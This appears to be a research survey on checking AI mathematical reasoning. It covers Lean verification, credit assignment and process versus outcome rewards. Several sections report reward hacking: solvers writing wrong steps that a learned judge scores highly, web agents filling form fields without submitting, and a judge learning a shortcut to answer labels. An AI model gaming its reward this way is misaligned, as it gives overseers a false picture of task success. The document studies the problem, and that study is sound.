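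Ten invalid proofs are also too few to establish a low rate of false acceptance. A verifier that accepted 20% of invalid proofs would still reject all ten about 11% of the time. With a single prompt asking it to find flaws or gaps, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on all 21 proofs. Sun suspects that its training data included material about these public problems.

### What Lean certifies

Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. Neither a persuasive style nor the number of earlier failed attempts affects whether the kernel accepts a proof.

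The kernel certifies only the formal statement, and translating a theorem into that form can change its meaning. Suppose someone translates the algebra problem as "for all whole numbers p and q that are roots of x² − 6x + 4 = 0, p² + q² = 44". Lean would accept a proof of this. The equation has no whole-number roots, so the statement is true with any number in place of 44.

Translation errors are common in automated work. In *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system translated 143 theorems from computer-science papers into Lean. With GLM-5.3, Lean accepted 97.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.3% also kept the original meaning. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 99.3% and 61.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether the meaning was kept, so the strongest kind of check still relied on a fallible model to decide whether it was checking the right theorem.

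Even when a theorem is translated correctly into Lean, a successful check doesn't validate the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, so Lean confirmed the statement without checking the user's argument.

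### Proof agents with and without Lean

Agents that work in ordinary language can use ideas from any part of mathematics, including areas that Lean's library barely covers. Rethlas, one of the systems in Liu's notes, has one agent write a proof and another referee it. The referee sees the proof but not the reasoning that led to it, and the process repeats until the referee reports no errors or gaps. On a problem about algebraic groups, Rethlas found a correct proof in 44 minutes with GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.5 Pro on its own gave a wrong one. The accepted proof still had a small flaw, since it cited a published theorem whose statement didn't include the part the argument needed.

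Small rates of false acceptance add up in longer projects. In Danus, a larger system, several agents add results to a shared collection once a model judge accepts them. In one project it collected 3,157 results, of which the final proof used 499. If one accepted result in 1,000 were false, a proof using 499 accepted results would have a 39% chance of containing at least one false result. Liu lists occasional false acceptances among the system's limitations.

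Turing Agent, a formal agent, avoids that build-up. When it divides a theorem into smaller claims, Lean must first confirm that the claims together imply the theorem. Separate agents can then prove the claims in parallel. Given Lean statements and informal proofs of 248 theorems, the system proved about 83% of them. Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code did slightly better with one of the two underlying models, so the special design wasn't essential for proving these theorems.

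Turing Agent also completed three Lean proofs that OpenAI had left unfinished in a collection of AI-written research. One, about how long a random logic puzzle stays solvable as more conditions are added, required 108 supporting results. Another is less impressive than it appears, because the research result concerned number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0, but the system proved a theorem about ordinary ones, in which it never does. OpenAI's existing Lean code already contained most of that argument.

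The two approaches also work together. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Rethlas solved an open algebra problem from 2014, and a second system, Archon, translated the solution into Lean and filled gaps in the written argument. A person then only needed to check that the main statement and its definitions had the intended meaning, which is much less work than refereeing the whole proof.

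### Navier–Stokes: a very large search with a sound check

A sound check matters more as the search gets larger. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". If all the agents worked the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours. If each had produced one wrong proof per hour, a check that accepted one wrong proof in 10,000 would have let 88 through. The published proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean code, so confidence in the theorem doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed or how convincing they looked.

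Lean could confirm that the proof was correct, but not that the theorem was the most interesting one to prove. Liu writes that the version with an outside force is expected to be much easier than the version without one. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of the harder version in November 2026, with about 600,000 lines of Lean code, but they had not released the proof's numerical part when Liu wrote.

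The written paper also needs its own review. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of it with the Lean code and found that the arguments differ. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in Lean uses five and is therefore weaker. For another bound, the Lean code contains a different inequality with a different proof. They don't claim that the written versions are wrong, and the main theorem still holds because the Lean proof is complete without them. But other mathematicians who want to use the four-derivative lemma would have to check its written proof themselves or use the weaker version proved in Lean.

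## Can a correct or wrong final answer show which step mattered?

Lean checks every step of a formal proof, but a check on a final answer gives only one bit of information, right or wrong, however long the solution. The credit assignment problem is to work out which steps deserve credit or blame, and it gets harder as solutions get longer. Zhang's (2026) survey of the problem, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a solution to a grade-school problem at about 500 tokens and DeepSeek-R1's average on AIME 2025 at about 23,000. In one test of software agents, attempts averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

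GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a false line in a successful attempt gets credit and a correct line in a failed one gets blame. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts. It can work because a useful step appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so its average credit is higher.

The less a step changes the chance of success, the more attempts it takes to detect its effect from final answers. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, a standard statistical test needs about 400 attempts with the step and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the step raises the chance to only 51%, the test needs about 39,000 of each.

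A cleaner method is to return to the state just before the step, try the step and an alternative, and compare how often each leads to success. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of the step's effect as long as everything else stays the same. For an unaided model, the text so far is nearly the whole state. For an agent, the software also has to restore files, web pages and anything else that affects the result. Records of past attempts alone may not even show whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose an agent restarts a server exactly when it has a hidden fault, and the task always succeeds. The records would look the same whether the restarts saved the task or were unnecessary and would have ruined it on a healthy server.

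### Why adding up step scores misleads

Emadi (2026) points out in *The Critical Horizon* that adding up the scores for individual steps is the wrong way to grade a solution when every step has to be right. With 100 steps and 99% accuracy on each, the expected score is 99 out of 100, but the chance that all 100 steps are right is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

That calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they all fell in the same few solutions, 99% of solutions could be flawless with the same accuracy per step. The calculation also gives the chance of a flawless solution, which differs from the chance of a right answer because a model may notice and replace a wrong line, or two errors may cancel out.

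Rewarding only flawless solutions also gives a weaker model almost no reward for improving. Raising accuracy per step from 95% to 95.1% raises the share of flawless 100-step solutions from 0.59% to only 0.66%, while an increase from 99% to 99.1% raises it from 36.6% to 40.5%. Emadi suggests rewarding the number of correct steps early in training and gradually shifting the reward to flawless solutions.

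Another option is to grade a solution by its worst step. Step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 2.8, as do four scores of 0.7, but the first solution probably contains an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses this principle to train a process reward model from final answers alone. The model has to learn which step made an answer wrong while learning to score the steps.

### How evidence about an early step fades

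Final answers carry less information about early steps than about late ones, because later steps can spoil good work or repair bad work. Suppose each later step has a 2.6% chance of making a sound partial solution flawed, and the same chance of making a flawed one sound. Solutions that start sound are more likely to end sound than those that start flawed, but the difference in probability is multiplied by about 0.948 at each step. It is 59 percentage points after ten steps, 7 after 50 and about half a point after 100.

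The number of attempts needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse of its square. The factor that matters is therefore 0.948², or about 0.90. Emadi calls this factor η and proves that, if it stays below 1 at every step, evidence about an early step fades exponentially with its distance from the answer. The simplified formula for the greatest distance at which final answers can still be informative, the critical horizon, is

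critical horizon = ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η).

- **n** is the number of attempts with known outcomes.
- **Δ²** measures how different the partial solutions are immediately after the step, depending on whether the step was right or wrong.
- **η** is the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm.

With 10,000 attempts and Δ² = 0.2, the horizon is about 47 steps at η = 0.85 and 72 at η = 0.90. The table applies the formula to other values, keeping Δ² at 0.2.

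| η | Horizon with 10,000 attempts | Horizon with 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21 | 34 |
| 0.85 | 47 | 75 |
| 0.90 | 72 | 116 |
| 0.95 | 148 | 238 |
| 0.99 | 756 | 1,214 |

Collecting a hundred times more data extends the horizon by only about 60%, while a modest change in η can double it. At η = 0.85, every ten steps beyond the horizon multiply the required number of attempts by about five. If later steps never blur the difference, η is 1 and there is no horizon.

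Emadi uses this result to explain why networks in earlier research, trained on final outcomes to predict success from a partial solution, often gave nearly the same prediction for every early step. If the outcomes contain almost no information about those steps, a constant prediction may be close to the best available.

### More attempts or more checks?

Sampling more attempts at each problem does little to extend the horizon, especially if they tend to succeed or fail together. If the outcomes of W attempts have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

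W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 and found that 16 attempts were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At η = 0.85, that adds about five steps to the horizon. Even 16 fully independent attempts would add only 17.

The correlation probably comes from pooling problems of different difficulty, since most attempts at an easy problem succeed and most attempts at a hard one fail. Samples from one fixed partial solution are independent, so 16 continuations estimate its state value as well as the usual formula predicts. The 1/ρ limit applies to what can be learned about steps in general from a fixed set of problems.

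Intermediate checks help more, because evidence about a step only has to last until the next check. Emadi proves that when η is the same at every step, evenly spaced checks are best for the step that is hardest to judge. For a 100-step solution with η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2, judging the earliest steps from the final answer would take about 57 million attempts according to the formula. Checks after steps 33 and 66 would reduce that to about 1,300. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for three other arrangements.

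Checks should be closer together in any parts of a solution where the evidence weakens faster. The calculation assumes that each check judges the partial solution correctly. If a check makes mistakes, some of the evidence is lost, so the next check has to come sooner.

### When the total reward is enough

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion about outcome supervision. They prove that, with adequate data, learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from a reward for each step, up to polynomial factors in solution length. The extra data needed may grow like a power of the length, but not exponentially.

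The method estimates step rewards from the totals, as one might work out prices from restaurant bills. Suppose tea and cake cost £5, tea and soup £7, and coffee and cake £6. Soup then costs £2 more than cake, so coffee and soup cost £8, even though no bill includes both. The method fits step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then passes them to an ordinary algorithm for learning from step rewards.

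The bills are enough because each item appears on at least one of them. For a language model, data coverage means that the recorded attempts include the situations and choices that the newly trained model will meet. Jia and colleagues measure it with a ratio,

C is the largest ratio, across all states and choices, of how often the new model makes a choice in a given state to how often the recorded attempts include it.

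Suppose each of 20 steps offers two options and the recorded attempts chose between them at random. The new model always takes the first option. Its complete path appears in only one of about a million recorded attempts (2²⁰), but each of its individual choices appears in half of them. If the state at each step doesn't depend on the earlier choices, C is only 2. The number of attempts their method needs then grows at most in proportion to

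C × H³ / ε²,

where H is the number of steps and ε is the acceptable loss of average reward. Earlier analyses often used the coverage of complete paths, which would put a million in place of the 2.

A polynomial gap can still be large, since H³ is a million for a solution of H = 100 steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* estimates the gap for a related task, training a verifier. If different models can reach the same answers by different reasoning, training the verifier takes about H/ln H times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. In a test on mathematics problems averaging 14.3 steps, the measured ratio was 4.8 and the predicted ratio was 5.4.

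Research on learning by imitation also finds a non-exponential gap between training on full chains and training on answers alone. For a broad class of simple token predictors, *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of training examples needed doesn't depend on the chain's length if each example includes the full chain. With answers alone, the number can grow in proportion to the length, according to *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026).

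Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the equivalence to models that collect new attempts as they learn, but they also construct a two-step problem where it fails. The reward in that problem depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly like d² when the model receives a reward for each step, but exponentially in d when it receives only the total. Credit assignment can therefore be very hard even in a short solution if the total hides the useful part of each step's reward.

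### Rewarding changes in state value

Jia and colleagues also show how to turn outcomes into valid step rewards when a model can continue from partial solutions. They reward each step by its advantage, which is how much better the step is than the average step from the same state. For text, this equals the state value after the step minus the state value before it.

Compare two solutions that both start from a state value of 0.5:

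| Solution | State value after each of four steps | Sum of values | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in a wrong answer | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| Ends in a right answer | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

Adding up the values favours the wrong solution because it looked promising for longer. This doesn't happen with the changes in value, which always add up to the final result minus the starting value, so staying in a promising state earns no extra reward. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage function of any model, even a weak one, as a step reward leaves the best strategy unchanged. They also construct a case in which rewarding the values leads to a worse strategy.

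Estimating these changes takes a lot of computation. Sampling 16 continuations after each of 40 steps requires 640 continuations for a single solution. The estimates measure whether a step helps reach the right answer, not whether it is true. In the algebra problem, the false line p + q = −6 still leads to 28, so it might not lower the state value.

### Why the two results are compatible

The exponential limit and the polynomial guarantee answer different questions under different assumptions.

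| | Emadi | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tell whether a particular step was right | Find a strategy with a high average reward |
| Evidence | Final outcomes | Total rewards and the states along the way |
| Main assumption | Each later step blurs the evidence by at least a fixed factor | The data cover the new model's states and choices |
| Attempts needed as length grows | Exponentially more for early steps | Polynomially more if coverage stays adequate |

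Emadi argues that the equivalence theorem's setting excludes long reasoning, because coverage gets exponentially worse with length when each step can fail. Getting the right answer is also a different goal from getting every step right. At the edge of the horizon for 10,000 attempts, getting a step right changes the chance of a correct answer by at most half a percentage point. A model can therefore get that step wrong and still have a nearly optimal success rate, although the effects of many such steps could add up. A false step still matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the argument, even if it rarely changes the answer.

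### Which assumptions fit real chains of thought?

Emadi tested the fading of evidence and the critical horizon only on artificial chains with a known η. These tests confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that a language model's reasoning behaves this way or what its η would be.

The paper's experiment on real reasoning tested step scores instead. Of 50 GSM8K solutions with 23 to 48 steps, eight (16%) had a wrong answer even though an automatic check rated at least 80% of their steps correct. With only 50 solutions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. In six of the eight, the check rated every step correct. It looked only at whether the calculations were consistent, so it couldn't catch a misread question or a mistake in copying out the answer. Those six cases are therefore better evidence that the check is weak than that correct steps can add up to a wrong answer.

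As models get better at recovering from mistakes, their final answers provide less evidence about those mistakes. When Silver and colleagues inserted an early error, Command R7B lost most of its accuracy on grade-school problems, so a handful of final answers would be enough to detect the effect. DeepSeek-R1 lost only about two percentage points on competition problems, and detecting that difference would take about 3,600 attempts with the error and 3,600 without it.

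The coverage assumption is harder to satisfy. If the state is the exact text so far, two long solutions almost never share a state. In the example with 20 choices, C would rise from 2 to about a million because the last state would contain the whole path. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of coverage are essentially the same when each token is a separate choice.

Grouping texts with the same mathematical content would improve coverage, and Emadi defines a state this way. But the grouping works only if the content alone is enough to predict what comes next, and Liu and colleagues showed in their first-token experiments that wording can matter too. Small prediction errors may be tolerable. Emadi calculates that if the grouping mispredicts each next state by up to 0.001, the total error over 50 steps is at most 0.1, on a scale where 1 means completely different outcomes.

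A final answer also provides more information about the steps when it depends closely on them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that write out their thoughts before predicting whether a solution is right. If correct steps largely determine a correct answer, the model's thoughts must contain information about the steps for its predictions to be accurate. The argument weakens if the model can predict the result from a shortcut, or if wrong steps often lead to right answers. A long calculation in which every line affects the result fits the condition well, but a chain of thought in which the model tries several ideas and abandons most of them doesn't.

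## Does rewarding intermediate steps improve reasoning?

Final answers reveal little about the early steps of a long solution, so an alternative is to reward the steps themselves. In most experiments, this has made models' steps more accurate but improved their final answers only a little or not at all. When the rewards come from a learned model instead of an exact check, they can make both the steps and the answers worse, because the model being trained learns to write steps that score well but are wrong.

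### The early experiments

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision using a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and had people check how many of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step.

With outcome supervision, the model was given five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. With process supervision, it trained on about 7,100 solutions written by people. In the last row of the table, it also trained on solutions built by sampling 96 candidates for each step and keeping the one that a process reward model scored highest. At test time, every system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one.

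| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong answer | Right answer with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then step rewards | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

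Process supervision barely changed the number of wrong answers but greatly reduced the number of wrong steps behind right answers. Most of that reduction came from imitating human solutions, since the fourth row involved no grading of steps. The reward model trained on final answers also judged steps fairly well. Its scores agreed more closely with human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on, which Uesato and colleagues found surprising and thought might be specific to GSM8K.

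The raters often disagreed, so these percentages are uncertain. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both raters had to object to a step, and rises to 22.8% if one objection was enough. The 3.8% ranges from 0.5% to 7.1% in the same way.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a stronger model (the base version of GPT-4), harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly. The finished process reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimates that each step was right:

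score = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T.

Ten steps at 0.97 each give 0.74. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.15.

This reward model chose among many sampled solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

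Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a smaller scale. They used the large reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with different labels. One small model got a label for each step, another got the large model's verdict on the whole solution, and a third got only a check of the final answer. When the small models chose among 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did best at every training set size, so labels that show where a solution went wrong are evidently more useful than labels that show only that it did.

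But this experiment trained only the judge and kept the solver fixed. A solver trained on the judge's scores could adapt to the judge's mistakes. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also cautioned that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

### Where step labels come from

Human labels are the most trusted, but they are slow and expensive to collect. A cheaper method scores each step by the state value after it, which researchers estimate by sampling continuations called rollouts.

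These labels can be wrong because state value, the chance of reaching the correct answer from a given point, can be high even after a false step. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model notices the error and recovers in 3 of 8 continuations. The step scores 3/8 = 0.375. A common rule labels a step good if any continuation succeeds, so this wrong step would be labeled good.

With more sampling, that rule labels more wrong steps as good. If the model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, at least one of 8 continuations will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), and at least one of 32 will almost always succeed. The rule also commonly rejects correct steps on hard problems. If the model finishes from a correct step only 10% of the time, all 8 continuations will fail 43% of the time. A better solver doesn't fix the labeling, because a model that recovers from inserted errors as well as DeepSeek-R1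 did will cause more wrong steps to be labeled good.

Rollouts also take a fair amount of compute. For a solution with ten steps of equal length, sampling eight continuations after each of the first nine steps generates as much text as 36 complete solutions.

In ProcessBench, a common test of step judging, a model must name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* lists results for two reward models built from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, and the one trained on rollout labels scored 28.9. On the hardest of the four sets of problems, they scored 44.3 and 7.7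 respectively.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 61.7 after training with a newer method that removes some of the noise from rollout labels. The same model scored higher, at 63.8, without this training, when the researchers simply asked it to judge the steps.

A program can also label steps whose claims it can check. This avoids both problems but works only in some subjects.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 dropped step rewards and tree search

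DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and gave up on them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. When a model writes "wait, maybe try induction" and abandons the idea two lines later, it isn't obvious whether that is one step or three, or whether any of them is wrong. Second, it is hard to judge a step's correctness automatically, and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the solver raises its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates training.

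The worry about reward hacking went beyond step rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several AI projects from their published reports, notes that DeepSeek used no neural reward model for R1-Zero, the version that preceded R1. DeepSeek instead used simple rules to check the answer and the format.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to play Go. The language model split its answers into marked steps, a value model estimated how promising each partial answer was, and the team trained both models on the search results. One obstacle was the size of the search. A chess position with 27 legal moves leads to about 20,000 sequences of three moves, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens. The other obstacle was the value model, which guides every step, so its errors directly affect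 what the language model writes. The team found it hard to train a value model good enough for the search to keep improving the language model. Tree search with a value model trained beforehand could still help at test time.

These reports cover what didn't work for one team in one project. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training worked best when the failed path chosen to learn from was the model's most confident mistake, which gave an average score 0.86 points higher than a random choice. DeepSeek itself later used a learned verifier to reward a model that writes proofs, after training another model to catch errors the verifier invented.

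Reward hacking can happen without a learned judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes agents that are rewarded for each step on a web page and so keep filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. Rewarding steps only when the whole task succeeds removes that incentive, but there may be no successes early in training, so the agent again learns nothing.

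### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) reverse the gate and use step scores only on problems where every attempt fails. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from these problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they made up 45.6% of the training problems from one competition set, and 39.9% after one pass of ordinary training.

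If some answers are right and others wrong, VeriGate is identical to GRPO. If all are wrong, a process reward model scores the steps, and each step gets credit for its own score and every later one:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_T.

Adding each score to all the scores after it turns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 into 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The method then subtracts the average of these sums over all the attempts at the problem and divides by their standard deviation, so a habit that raises every sum equally is not rewarded.

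Other habits could still increase the reward. If step scores can't be negative, adding them up can give a long solution a higher total than a short one. Ten mediocre steps scored 0.5 each start with a sum of 5, compared with 2.7 for three good steps scored 0.9 each.

Removing the gate shows how much it matters. The table gives the smaller model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
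|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 10.0% |
| The same, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Rewarding step scores alone cut accuracy on grade-school problems from 71.1% to 31.2%. Step scores rose quickly during training, but the share of right answers barely changed. The 7-billion-parameter model was much less affected, averaging 40.9% compared with 42.0% for GRPO.

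Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two model sizes, but these are averages of relative gains. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Much of the smaller model's gain came from a single test, and the larger model rose from 6.67% to 10% on AIME 2024 by solving one more problem out of 30. Dr. GRPO, a simpler correction to GRPO that doesn't score steps, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model.

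They also scored the models' solutions with a second process reward model that wasn't used in training. The version trained only on step scores got 0.51 from the reward model used in its training and 0.03 from the second one. VeriGate got 0.20 and 0.14. VeriGate's steps were therefore rated higher by the second model, but both versions still answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly.

### Learning to judge steps from answers alone

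A process reward model may not need step labels for training. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a judge that reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. The judge's reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and nothing grades its step labels. The method, TIPS, relies on the outcome being easier to predict after the judge has checked the steps properly.

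One of the paper's examples is a problem whose answer is 0 raised to a very large power. The solution applies the rule that any positive number to the power of 0 is 1, and so answers 1. The judge, a small Qwen3 model, detects in its thinking that 0 is the base here, not the exponent, and uses this error to conclude that the answer is wrong.

Training on only 3,200 labelled solutions raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 without long thinking scored 79.4, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 and the older o1-mini scored 87.9. Written thinking was essential to the improvement, as a related model gained 13.9 points with it but only 0.7 when it had to give the labels directly.

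Training made the judge much better at finding errors but barely better at choosing answers. When it picked one of eight solutions written by another model, its accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 72.8% before training and 67.8% for majority voting. A perfect judge would have reached 78.1%. To choose well, a judge mostly needs to tell right answers from wrong ones, and this judge could already do much of that before training, without locating the error.

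With this method, an older Qwen2.5 model kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but the quality of its step labels peaked early and then fell, which suggests that it had found a shortcut to the answer label. On tasks with tools, where a failure may come from something the agent never did, the method improved detection of the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. The main experiments use the judge to find errors and select solutions, so they don't show whether a solver could train on the judge's labels without learning to exploit them.

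### Checking claims with a program

Rewards from an exact check are harder to exploit. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, had models solve chess puzzles in a fixed format. For each candidate move, the model makes claims such as whether the move captures a piece, the chance of winning after it and the likely continuation. It then names the best move. A program extracts these claims and checks them against the rules of chess and a chess engine's analysis. Kim and colleagues call this verifiable process supervision.

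The reward combines the quality of the chosen move with the accuracy of the claims. Claims that the model still gets wrong count for more. If μₖ is the recent average reward for one type of claim, its weight is proportional to

exp((1 − μₖ) / T),

where T controls how strongly the weights differ. With T = 0.5, a type that averages 0.9 and one that averages 0.5 get weights of 0.31 and 0.69.

All the models in the table were first trained to imitate about 10,000 examples of the required format, or the equivalent for grade-school mathematics. "Consistent" means the answer agreed with the model's analysis.

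| Model and measure | Imitation only | Answer rewards | Answer and claim rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess: correct | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, chess: consistent | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chess: correct | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chess: consistent | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics: correct | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
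| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics: consistent | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

Rewarding claims as well as answers did not meaningfully change answer accuracy, but it greatly improved the written steps, which answer rewards alone had made worse. In mathematics, 65.8% of written calculations were arithmetically correct with answer rewards alone, compared with 90.5% with both rewards.

Some of this is unsurprising because the evaluation mostly measures the claims that training rewarded. A consistent analysis can also be wrong. The two chess models' stated chances of winning were still off by 22 and 29 percentage points on average, compared with 45 and 73 when training rewarded only answers.

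Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a much larger effect on accuracy in a July 2026 comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K and used a program to compare each intermediate result with a reference solution. The reward was

R = λ × (share of steps that are correct) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0).

An attempt with three of four steps right and a wrong answer scores 0.75 when λ is 1 and 0 when λ is 0. For three of the settings, Palandye and colleagues also had solutions to 45 of the problems checked for contradictions and unsupported jumps.

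| Weight on steps (λ) | Accuracy | Sound working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | – |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | – |
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the best accuracy but the worst working. The solutions were more than six steps too long on average and often contradicted themselves. Palandye and colleagues conclude that step rewards improve both accuracy and working, but their figures support the claim about working only when the final answer also counts towards the reward.

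These are single runs of a very small model, so the dip at λ = 0.1 may not mean anything. The last step in a reference solution is also usually the final answer, so even the "steps only" setting rewarded right answers. Still, step rewards alone helped here but did a lot of damage in the VeriGate experiments, most likely because the rewards here came from comparing numbers with a worked solution, while VeriGate's came from a model's judgment.

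### Rewarding paths that Lean has checked

Formal logic allows a stricter check. In *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads some facts and decides whether a statement is true, false or impossible to determine. For example, the facts might be that every bird in a reserve has a ring and that Kit is a bird in the reserve, and the statement might be that Kit has a ring. The model tries to prove the statement in Lean, tries to prove its opposite, argues that neither proof is possible, and then gives its verdict. Lean checks the two proofs but can't check the argument that neither is possible, which gets no reward for verification.

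The whole response then receives the usual GRPO advantage, based on the verdict and the format, and the text of each part receives an extra advantage based on how well that part did.

The full system beat the best alternative by 1.83 points with Qwen3-8B, 6.39 with Qwen3-4B and 5.00 with Llama 3.1 8B. Very little of this came from the step rewards, at least with Qwen3-8B, the model for which Chen and colleagues separated the parts:

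| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 80.7% |
| With the problem also stated in Lean | 90.0% |
| Plus training with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Plus training with answer rewards | 92.7% |
| Plus training with answer and path rewards | 93.7% |
| Full system, which also repairs proofs using Lean's error messages | 96.5% |

Rewarding the reasoning path improved accuracy by about one percentage point over rewarding the answer. That is roughly 16 of 1,700 questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Random rewards did nearly as well as real ones. The repairs helped more, but they depend on outside feedback.

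In a more informative test, Chen and colleagues kept the same path rewards but applied them to the wrong text. All three versions did worse than training with no path rewards. Accuracy was 90.8% when each reward was spread over the whole response, 86.9% when the rewards were applied to random stretches of text, and 72.8% when they were swapped between the proof and the disproof.

### Errors that show up later

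That is a problem because an error often becomes visible later than the step that caused it. In the algebra problem, a judge that reads forward could accept the assumption that the roots are whole numbers and object only several lines later, when no pairs of numbers are left to try. Punishing those later lines, whose arithmetic is correct, would teach the model to avoid sound checks without discouraging the bad assumption.

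Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to trace such errors to their source. They use a language model to check whether each step follows from what came before and whether it gives a valid basis for what comes next. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, they split that part of the solution into smaller pieces and check again. They then list up to five steps that could be the source, rewrite each one and check whether the inconsistency disappears.

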